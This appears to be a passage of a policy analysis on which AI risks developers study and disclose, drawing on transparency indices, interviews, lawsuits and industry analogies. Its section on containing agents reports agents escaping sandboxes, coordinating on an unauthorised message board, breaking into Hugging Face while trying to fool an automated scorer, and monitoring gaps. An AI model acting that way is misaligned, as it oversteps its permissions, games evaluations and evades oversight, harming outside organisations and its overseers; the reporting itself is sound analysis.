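
The index also covers everything from the supply of training data to a model's use after release, so a company's total score could fall without any change in its reporting on bias. According to Reuel and colleagues, the earlier edition checked risk tests only in broad terms, such as whether a developer had evaluated unintentional harm. Companies also differ in how much they participate. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The index's staff prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

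### Differences between companies

The averages below, which cover only release documents, show that leading developers differ in which topics they leave out. If they all faced roughly the same incentives, we would expect them to leave out roughly the same topics.

| Developer | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Financial cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
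| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta came close to full marks on the environment and scored zero on labour. Anthropic, which had the best safety framework in SaferAI's ratings, scored zero on both. Google was the only one of the six to average more than 1 on privacy. Each row mixes models from different years, which favours companies that released more of their models when everyone reported more. That can't explain differences this large.

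Meta's environmental score may be related to how it releases models. Seven of its eight models in the study are open, meaning anyone can download them. Open models had nearly twice the odds of a more detailed report on financial cost, and probably had higher odds of one on environmental impact too, though the evidence for that is weaker. People who plan to run a model on their own machines want to know about hardware, so a developer that wants them as users has a product reason to publish such details, while one that sells access through its own servers can withhold them.

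Based on the four incentives, developers were expected to publish little on environmental cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did publish little, but Meta published much more than expected. Developers were also expected to publish heavily on bias in mid-2024. The larger developers did report more on bias than the field as a whole, but reporting on bias fell sooner than expected.

### How developers explain the gaps

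The interviews give some idea of motives, which scores can't show. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, one of them at a startup. Two worked at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations.

The questions may have influenced some of the answers. Interviewers showed people charts of the falling scores before asking for reasons. When they asked about barriers to reporting, they gave examples, including legal risk and harm to a company's reputation or investor relations. The interviews are good evidence that these motives exist, but not of how common they are at the largest developers.

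The interviews gave the clearest support to product fit and regulation as reasons for running evaluations. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another mentioned compliance and the wish to "reduce risk surface", so that a company can make decisions it is comfortable with. These are reasons to run a test, but they don't require a company to publish the result.

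Interviewees suggested that concern for reputation led companies to test for some risks and stay silent about others. They thought companies tested hard for sensitive content because a hateful answer would embarrass them. A university researcher said toxicity already has a place in "the corporate risk management model", while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to a company's reputation. On the environment, an employee who develops evaluations said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

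The most likely reason for the difference is that anyone can post a model's hateful answer online, but nobody outside the company can see how much electricity it uses. A company therefore gains by finding hateful answers before its users do, but disclosing its electricity use hurts it. The scoring rule for reputation is based on this assumption.

Politics changed the reputational stakes for bias. The employee who spoke of product adoption said that bias was not a priority at the moment and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Companies that downplay bias may still test for it, in which case part of the fall in the bias scores reflects less disclosure rather than less study.

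Liability hardly comes up in the interviews. None of the published quotations mentions a lawsuit, although the interviewers had offered legal risk as a possible answer. Reuel and colleagues recommend safe harbours for developers who report in good faith, partly to reduce legal fears, but their interviews don't show that such fears keep developers quiet. The seven topics may be poorly suited to revealing these fears, because a developer has more reason to fear a lawsuit when a customer has been injured than when its carbon emissions are high.

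The interviews also suggest that staff values don't explain the neglect of these topics. One company employee rated labour conditions as "of the highest importance", and another thought they deserved more attention. A third said environmental damage was among the most important things to know about AI. Yet companies report almost nothing on labour and less and less on the environment. Committed employees may have kept research on misaligned behaviour going, but employees' concern has not been enough to get labour conditions into the cards.

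### Whether some impacts are too hard to measure

Developers may also leave out a topic because nobody knows how to measure it well. One company employee described designing new evaluation methods as "incredibly time consuming", and a non-profit interviewee cited a shortage of research staff. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and labour but reject it for environmental impact, because developers used to report that and then stopped.

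Universities and non-profits also release models, and they have less to lose commercially from an embarrassing figure. They should therefore report more than companies do on a topic if companies are protecting themselves, but just as little if the topic is hard to measure. This check is rough because the study includes only 8 models from universities and 12 from non-profits, compared with 155 from companies.

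Companies' weak reporting of environmental impact looks like self-protection. Universities averaged 1.50 for it and non-profits 1.33, but companies only 0.59. Free tools such as CodeCarbon estimate emissions from the hardware and the running time. Accurate estimates are difficult because the pollution from the same amount of electricity varies by place, and one interviewee complained that some cloud providers won't give even the postcode of a data centre. That could excuse a developer for not publishing its carbon dioxide emissions, but not for leaving out the number and type of chips, since disclosing those would have earned a 1. University models may also be smaller, which would make their figures easier to collect and less embarrassing.

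For privacy, companies averaged 0.30, non-profits 0.33 and universities 0.12. Companies are no more secretive than the others here, as one would expect if the main obstacle is a lack of suitable methods. Older techniques for protecting personal data are hard to adapt to models that generate text. But some testing is possible, since outsiders produced 162 privacy results and researchers know how to test whether a model will repeat personal details from its training data.

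Labour scores were similarly low for companies (0.13), non-profits (0.17) and universities (0.12). Difficulty is a weak excuse, because although the psychological effects of the work may be hard to assess, head counts and pay rates are not. Standards for judging the answers already exist, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Corporate secrecy isn't a complete explanation either, since organisations with no product to defend disclose just as little. It seems more likely that the people whose opinions matter to developers, such as customers, officials and reviewers, haven't been asking for this information.

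Bias is the hardest case to settle. The university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that "there are no evals" for it. Yet outsiders produced 465 bias results, and companies reported more on bias than universities did (0.76 against 0.38). Difficulty might explain the later decline if researchers had lost faith in the older tests. They had some reason to, since Ren and colleagues found that different parts of one bias test correlated in opposite directions with a model's general ability. But a developer that dropped a test for that reason could have said so in its card, and Reuel and colleagues found nobody who admitted to an omission.

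Companies have reason to study sensitive content because it can damage their reputation. An employee at a startup said the topic was also easier to define and measure once a cultural background had been chosen. The data don't show how much each factor matters.

Interviewees' proposed remedies reflect the same disagreement. One company employee asked for a "good, high quality framework" and automated tools, which would be enough if developers were willing to report but lacked the means. A non-profit interviewee thought better reporting would require legislation. A doctoral student who develops evaluations agreed that governments should be involved, but warned against letting companies supply all the technical experts.

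How hard a risk is to test for also depends partly on incentives. Tests are hard until someone pays to develop them, and companies have paid for some very hard ones. For example, nobody can safely observe whether a chatbot helps a stranger build a biological weapon, so developers produce extensive indirect evidence instead.

### Cards and safety reports from 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 11 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone:

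| Part of the weapons section | Pages |
|---|---|
| Overview and model of the threat | 21–22 |
| Assessment against capability thresholds | 23–28 |
| Additional fixed tests | 29 |
| Independent external testing | 30 |
| Whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed, and conclusion | 31 |

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a single paragraph on crowd workers. It contains no results, so it would score at most 1 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used. The difficulty of the two subjects is unlikely to explain the difference in length, since the facts about labour are easier to collect.

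xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has sections on malicious use and loss of control, followed by assessments of dangerous capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. None of these five headings is among the seven social impacts, on all of which xAI had scored zero. The card does show xAI taking up a new risk. It tested for harmful manipulation about two months before the June revision of its safety framework gave that risk a category of its own, so in this case the company studied the risk before it made the fuller written commitment.

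OpenAI's recent reporting covers both severe risks and everyday misuse. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than its predecessor, applies limits for users under 18 more consistently, and refuses fewer harmless requests. Customers dislike such refusals, so the company had a product reason as well as a reputational one to study sensitive content.

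OpenAI revised the alignment section of the same model's system card six days after publication. It explained which tests it had built after training the model and warned that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also added to the section on a model's reasoning about how it will be graded. Anthropic also gives alignment a prominent place. The opening summary of its July card for Claude Opus 5 starts with the tests required by its Responsible Scaling Policy and reports that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties.

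This openness contradicts the prediction that developers would publish little on misaligned behaviour. Developers have mostly stopped disclosing their carbon emissions, which are also embarrassing and hard for outsiders to see. One difference is that officials and outside testers now ask for evidence about loss of control, while few of them ask as persistently about electricity use.

Comparing these documents by length has limits. Google DeepMind publishes a separate model card for Gemini 4 Argon, so the 11 pages on weapons in the safety report don't mean that the company ignored bias. Cards also refer to one another. Google DeepMind's August card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its approach to evaluating ethics and content safety and for the model's known limitations. Reuel and colleagues would have scored the two documents together, which is fairer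 than counting the pages in one.

The borrowing is probably due to the pace of releases. According to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company published or updated the two Flash cards 23 days apart, and 16 Gemini cards between February and early November 2026. At that speed, a team has to decide which tests to repeat for every release and which results to carry over.

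## Before and after lawsuits, political shifts and incidents

Papers, frameworks and cards mostly show how companies treat different risks at the same moment, which makes it hard to tell which incentive matters. A sudden change in one incentive is a better test because most other possible explanations stay the same. For example, emotional dependence was about as hard to measure a month after the first family sued OpenAI as it was a month before, so if research on it increased sharply in that time, difficulty of measurement couldn't explain the increase.

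### What the comparison needs

This comparison requires the date the incentive changed and evidence of the company's work before and after that date. A study's start date matters more than its publication date, because a large trial published a month after a lawsuit almost certainly began before the lawsuit.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a risk or a company that the change didn't affect, because research on most AI risks was growing anyway. Suppose a company runs 2 tests of a risk on each model before it is sued and 8 afterwards. Over the same period, a rival that wasn't sued goes from 2 tests to 5. The sued company added 6 tests, but it would probably have added 3 of them without the suit, so the suit accounts for the other 3. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

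In practice the rival is usually affected too, since its lawyers read the same complaint. Some of the rival's 3 extra tests may therefore be due to the suit, in which case the comparison understates the suit's effect. Companies may also act before a lawsuit is filed if they expect one. Lawsuits follow injuries, which become more common as a product gains users, so research may increase after a suit because the problem has grown.

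### Emotional dependence and self-harm

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI.

OpenAI's research on the subject began before either date. In August 2024, it said in its system card for GPT-4o that it intended to study emotional reliance further. That autumn, its safety researchers began studying it with a team at MIT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey of more than 4,000 users and a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. According to The New York Times'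 *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before this work, which one researcher called "going into the darkness".

The results, published in March 2025, showed that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The trial assigned people to voice or text but did not set how long they used it, so lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. Still, a lawyer could quote the finding against the company, and it suggested that the heaviest users might be the ones to worry about.

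This study is clear evidence against the framework. Emotional dependence had the lowest total of the twelve risks in mid-2024, at −4, so the framework predicts little study or publication. The suit against Character.AI may have encouraged OpenAI to finish the work, but the topic was already on OpenAI's list two months before the suit. Anthropic also published an analysis of emotional conversations with Claude in June 2025, when nobody had sued it over such harm. Its results were more reassuring, since only about 3% of conversations were of this kind, so publishing them did the company less harm.

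Some mitigation also came before the suit against OpenAI. The company had released GPT-5 almost three weeks earlier, and *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI posted on the day the parents sued, reports that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI also had a product reason to act, since in April 2025 it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o within days because users found it absurdly flattering.

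After the suit, the work sped up. By late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions, as Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, along with results from new automated tests:

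| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | August GPT-5: responses that met OpenAI's standard | October GPT-5: responses that met OpenAI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The August version scored only 50% on emotional attachment, although OpenAI had advertised its improvement in that area. The new test used deliberately difficult conversations, so the score doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong. The scores of over 90% should also be treated with caution, because OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and marked the results. Outside clinicians recruited by OpenAI gave a less favourable assessment. On emotional attachment, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, and they agreed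 with one another only 71–77% of the time across the three subjects.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. This may be the most important change after the suit, because a company can drop a one-off study much more easily than a test it has promised to run on every release.

Growth in users could explain part of the increase. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The same rate would have meant 450,000 people in December 2024, when it had 300 million users. OpenAI published only the percentages, which sound smaller and could help it argue in court that such cases are rare.

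Other companies reacted to the suits in different ways. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and lost some of its keenest users as a result. But Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta began allowing explicit romantic role-play with its bots after the suits against Character.AI, so a lawsuit against one company evidently doesn't make every other company more careful.

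State governments also began suing OpenAI in 2026, starting with Florida on 1 June. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. British Columbia sued in September, and eight American states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry.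 It also faces dozens of private suits.

The state suits could cost OpenAI a lot of money. Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). It is too early to tell how the suits will affect research. They could lead to more testing, but employees may also write down fewer internal warnings if those warnings become the states' best evidence.

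### Copyright in training data

Companies started to disclose less about their training data around the time that copyright owners began to sue, but the dates don't fit the simple explanation that the lawsuits caused the change.

In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of training text and the share that came from each. Its report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave no details of the data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Authors first sued OpenAI that June, and The New York Times sued in December. But programmers had named OpenAI as a defendant in a lawsuit over the coding tool GitHub Copilot in November 2022, so the company already had some reason to worry about lawsuits over training data when it published the GPT-4 report.

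The GPT-4 report left out the model's size and the hardware used to train it, as well as details of the training data. Fear of copyright suits would explain only the omission about training data. OpenAI's wish to keep secrets from rivals would explain all three.

Meta's case points more towards liability. Its paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, listed seven types of source and named Books3, a collection of pirated books. When authors sued Meta on 7 July, their complaint relied on that list. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The paper still reported the model's size, computing time and carbon emissions, so Meta had become secretive about the data in particular. Eleven days is too short for the suit to have been the whole cause, but Meta could have anticipated the risk, since artists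 had sued the makers of image generators in January.

Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing training data may expose companies to liability, and suggest legal protection for companies that give researchers access. Writers suing Meta cited the list of training data in the Llama paper, so a company might want that protection before it publishes such a list again.

Only disclosure clearly changed after the suits. Companies may have analysed their data more thoroughly because their lawyers needed to know what was in it, but outsiders can't see that work. OpenAI did some mitigation by paying news organisations for their material, starting with the Associated Press in July 2023, though a licence also gives a company access to text it couldn't otherwise get.

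Ai2, the American non-profit, has kept publishing the full training data of its OLMo models. Ai2 differs from the companies in its legal exposure, but it also has no commercial secrets to protect, so the comparison can't show whether companies withhold their data because of legal risk or to protect secrets.

### Political bias

US federal policy on AI bias changed direction in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI and called for systems "free from ideological bias". On 23 July he signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and treated models' attention to diversity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy.

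Companies published more about political bias over the same months. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and reported that the new model refused fewer questions on debated political topics. In October, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded to reflect different political positions. In November, Anthropic released a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts, which anyone could use. Each pair contains requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay against it, and a grader checks whether the model puts equal effort into both.

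Companies disclosed more, and the new tests probably involved new research. Mitigation also changed, as companies trained their models to be more even-handed. The timing fits regulatory salience as an explanation, but the July order works through government purchasing, so it also gave companies a sales reason to act. The framework treats product fit and regulation as separate incentives, but they are hard to separate when the government is a customer.

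Companies may also test their models for political slant to avoid public embarrassment. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The episode showed that apparent political slant could embarrass a model's maker under any administration. A developer with no American government business would make a good comparison. If it added similar tests in 2025, concern about ordinary customers and critics was probably reason enough.

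The decline in reporting on demographic bias is a different matter, because most of it came before the change of administration. In the release documents that Reuel and colleagues scored, the average for bias then rose slightly:

| | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.32 | 0.42 | +0.10 |
| Privacy | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.16 |

Privacy is a reasonable comparison because the campaign against "woke" AI had little to do with it. Bias did better than privacy by 0.26 points. It should have fallen further than privacy if politics had silenced companies on bias. The samples are small and contain different developers, so the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the new government caused a sudden drop. The company employee who told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "something we downplay" may have been describing how politics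 kept reporting low, or how the company talked about its work.

The framework predicted that publication on demographic bias would fall after the political change, but the evidence so far is against that prediction. The framework did better on political bias, at least in direction, but it had no separate score for that risk, and anyone who scores it now already knows what happened.

### Containing AI agents

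Developers test agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and joined the attack mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

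| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic starts a company-wide effort to improve its security |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
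| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and describes new controls |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models again and delays GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes a policy on managing risks from training to release |

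Anthropic's response is the best evidence that the incident itself changed what companies studied. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems through an internet connection that should have been closed. The earliest happened in April.

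So Anthropic had held evidence for about three months that it could find in two days, but it hadn't looked. The search wasn't hard enough to explain the delay. The law, the product and the company's staff were much the same on 23 July as a week earlier, but everyone could now see how serious the consequences of an overlooked incident might be.

The decision to publish is harder for the framework to explain. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept them quiet. But publishing after OpenAI had advantages, because OpenAI had already taken most of the blame and Anthropic could contrast its own incidents with OpenAI's. Its post lists several differences, including that Anthropic had found its incidents through "a proactive review". Meta reported similar behaviour by its models in the same weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI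 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The main rival explanation is growing capability, which the companies themselves give. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company also pointed to Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

Earlier work supports this account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role, says the company had already paused internal access to a different model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and restored access several weeks before publishing. Anthropic had reported in April, in the card for Mythos Preview,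 that the model escaped a sandbox when researchers told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

Each company's monitoring before July helps separate the two explanations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes nearly the same gap. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, but this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

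At both companies, monitoring of evaluations lagged behind other containment work until July, then caught up within weeks. OpenAI now requires monitoring in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations until it had built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Growing capability probably explains why containment work was expanding, but if it were the only cause, monitoring of evaluations should have expanded at the same time. The incident explains why the work reached evaluations when it did.

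Study, mitigation and disclosure all increased, and this put a real burden on OpenAI. The company estimated that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. However, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

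OpenAI kept some control over the disclosure. It chose the dates that METR could investigate, which left out most of the early warnings in May and June. It could also redact anything not already public, although METR noted that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It also admitted that its worry that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected its judgement while drafting and editing. The gap between credit and blame can therefore influence independent investigators as well as the companies they investigate.

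The lawsuits came too late to have started these changes, but the threat of lawsuits came early enough that it could have. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. California announced its investigation in September. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with guidelines for investigating misalignment incidents, on 28 September, two days before California served its subpoena. California sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and OpenAI's new policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared two days later. The policy keeps the most advanced training off the internet and lets a central system stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such a system takes more than two days to design, so the suit itself can't be the reason for it.

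California's suit seeks a small penalty, $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free credits METR used. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and binding orders on how OpenAI operates, which could cost far more.

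California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

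The suit could discourage developers from tracking incidents, because a company that had monitored its agents less would have had fewer to admit. But California also blames OpenAI for monitoring too little and ignoring the warnings it had. If a court accepts that part of the case, developers could also be liable for choosing not to monitor their agents.

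## Research that companies did and did not publish

If California's accusations are true, OpenAI withheld findings about incidents it knew of. Anthropic, by contrast, hadn't looked for its three intrusions. These failures need different remedies, because a disclosure rule can only bring out studies that companies have already done.

Outsiders need internal documents, or people willing to describe what happened, to tell whether a company never studied a risk or studied it and didn't publish the results. The best examples come from older industries, because courts and regulators eventually made those companies disclose their records.

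### Tobacco, chemicals and sugar

American cigarette companies both avoided doing research and hid research they had done. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found in the US government's racketeering case against them, *United States v. Philip Morris*, that they had a "gentleman's agreement" not to do certain health research in their own laboratories. But in a 1968 memo, Philip Morris's head of research wrote that some rivals seemed to be expanding their biological studies despite the agreement.

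Philip Morris later did plenty of research itself, some of it at a laboratory it had bought in Germany. *Philip Morris Toxicological Experiments with Fresh Sidestream Smoke* (Schick and Glantz, 2005) reviewed that laboratory's unpublished reports from the 1980s, which showed that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, which bystanders breathe, was about four times as toxic per gram as the smoke a smoker inhales. In the United States, the company's psychologist Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. A journal accepted his paper in 1983, but Philip Morris made him withdraw it and closed his laboratory the next year. He told Congress about the work in April 1994, two weeks after the heads of the big tobacco companies had sworn there that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

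Without the documents that came out in court, sidestream smoke would have looked like a subject the company had never studied.

The chemical industry had a similar backlog. Since 1976, US law has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly when they learn that a product may pose a substantial risk. The EPA suspected that many hadn't, and in 1991 it offered them a deal. A company that searched its files and handed over overdue reports would pay a set sum for each, up to a total of $1 million, instead of fines that could reach $25,000 a day. More than 120 companies signed up and sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports.

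If ignorance protects a manufacturer, as Wagner argued, one would expect the companies' files to have contained less. Some of the toxicity information that seemed not to exist did exist but wasn't public. But the total probably exaggerates how much companies had concealed, because they had disagreed with the EPA about what counted as a substantial risk, and a company that had already reached the $1 million cap could submit more borderline reports without paying more. The deal also covered only existing studies, so it revealed nothing about chemicals that nobody had tested.

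Companies can also influence which questions other people study. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018), a systematic review, found 36 studies of this influence. In 19, researchers compared the topics that different funders supported and found that industry tends to favour marketable products and processes. Seven drew on internal company documents, which showed companies steering whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could affect their priorities. The evidence comes from fields such as medicine, tobacco and nutrition, and much of it is correlational, so companies may simply be funding people who already wanted to work on their products.

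An industry can influence what gets studied without suppressing any results. In *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) found that sugar trade groups knew sugar damaged teeth but promoted research on enzymes to break up plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay, which would have let people keep eating as much sugar. When a US government institute planned its research on tooth decay in 1971, it used 78% of what one trade group had submitted. A chatbot company could do something similar by funding research on kinder answers to lonely users but none on whether those users should spend less time with the chatbot.

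### Meta's research on young users

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), had copied before leaving. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that it had asked about 12 problems, and that on all of them except body image, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. It added that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. These are fair points, but outsiders could weigh them only because Haugen had leaked the slides.

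In 2020, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a court filing by American school districts, unsealed in November 2025, those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then stopped the project without publishing the result. One employee compared keeping quiet about the result to what the tobacco companies had done. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. Both accounts could be true. If a company drops flawed studies only when it dislikes the results, its published research will be misleading, but one abandoned study can't show whether Meta does this.

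On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. He testified that his managers ordered the recording deleted.

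The Washington Post, which had seen documents from current and former employees, reported that lawyers had advised researchers against collecting data on young children who used the headsets, because of regulatory concerns. US children's privacy law places duties on a company that actually knows a user is under 13, so not knowing can help a company avoid those duties. The same documents showed that after Haugen's leak, the lawyers had suggested doing sensitive research with attorneys, which could keep it out of court and make later dangers harder to find in the company's records.

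Meta called the allegations "nonsense" and said that its critics had combined a few examples into a false story. It had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety, and it said privacy rules required it to delete data from children under 13 whose parents hadn't consented. The number of approved studies gives some idea of ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether lawyers kept researchers away from the most damaging questions.

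### Research on job loss

Among AI developers, the closest case involves OpenAI's economists. In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, a response reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. His farewell message, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, described a tension between doing serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo.

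OpenAI hadn't always avoided the subject. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), three of its researchers and an economist at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist in October 2024. The move could have given the research a senior defender or brought it more in line with the company's public message.

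These accounts describe pressure on researchers, but they don't identify a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. Such pressure could also keep studies from being started, because economists who expect a refusal may stop proposing them. After a year or two, OpenAI would have nothing to withhold and could truthfully say it had suppressed no findings.

Anthropic has been more willing to talk about job loss. In May 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The company regularly publishes figures on what customers use Claude for. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface involved handing a task to Claude rather than collaborating with it, which counts against the claim that AI mostly assists workers. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, two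 of its economists, found that unemployment hadn't risen systematically in the most exposed occupations, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

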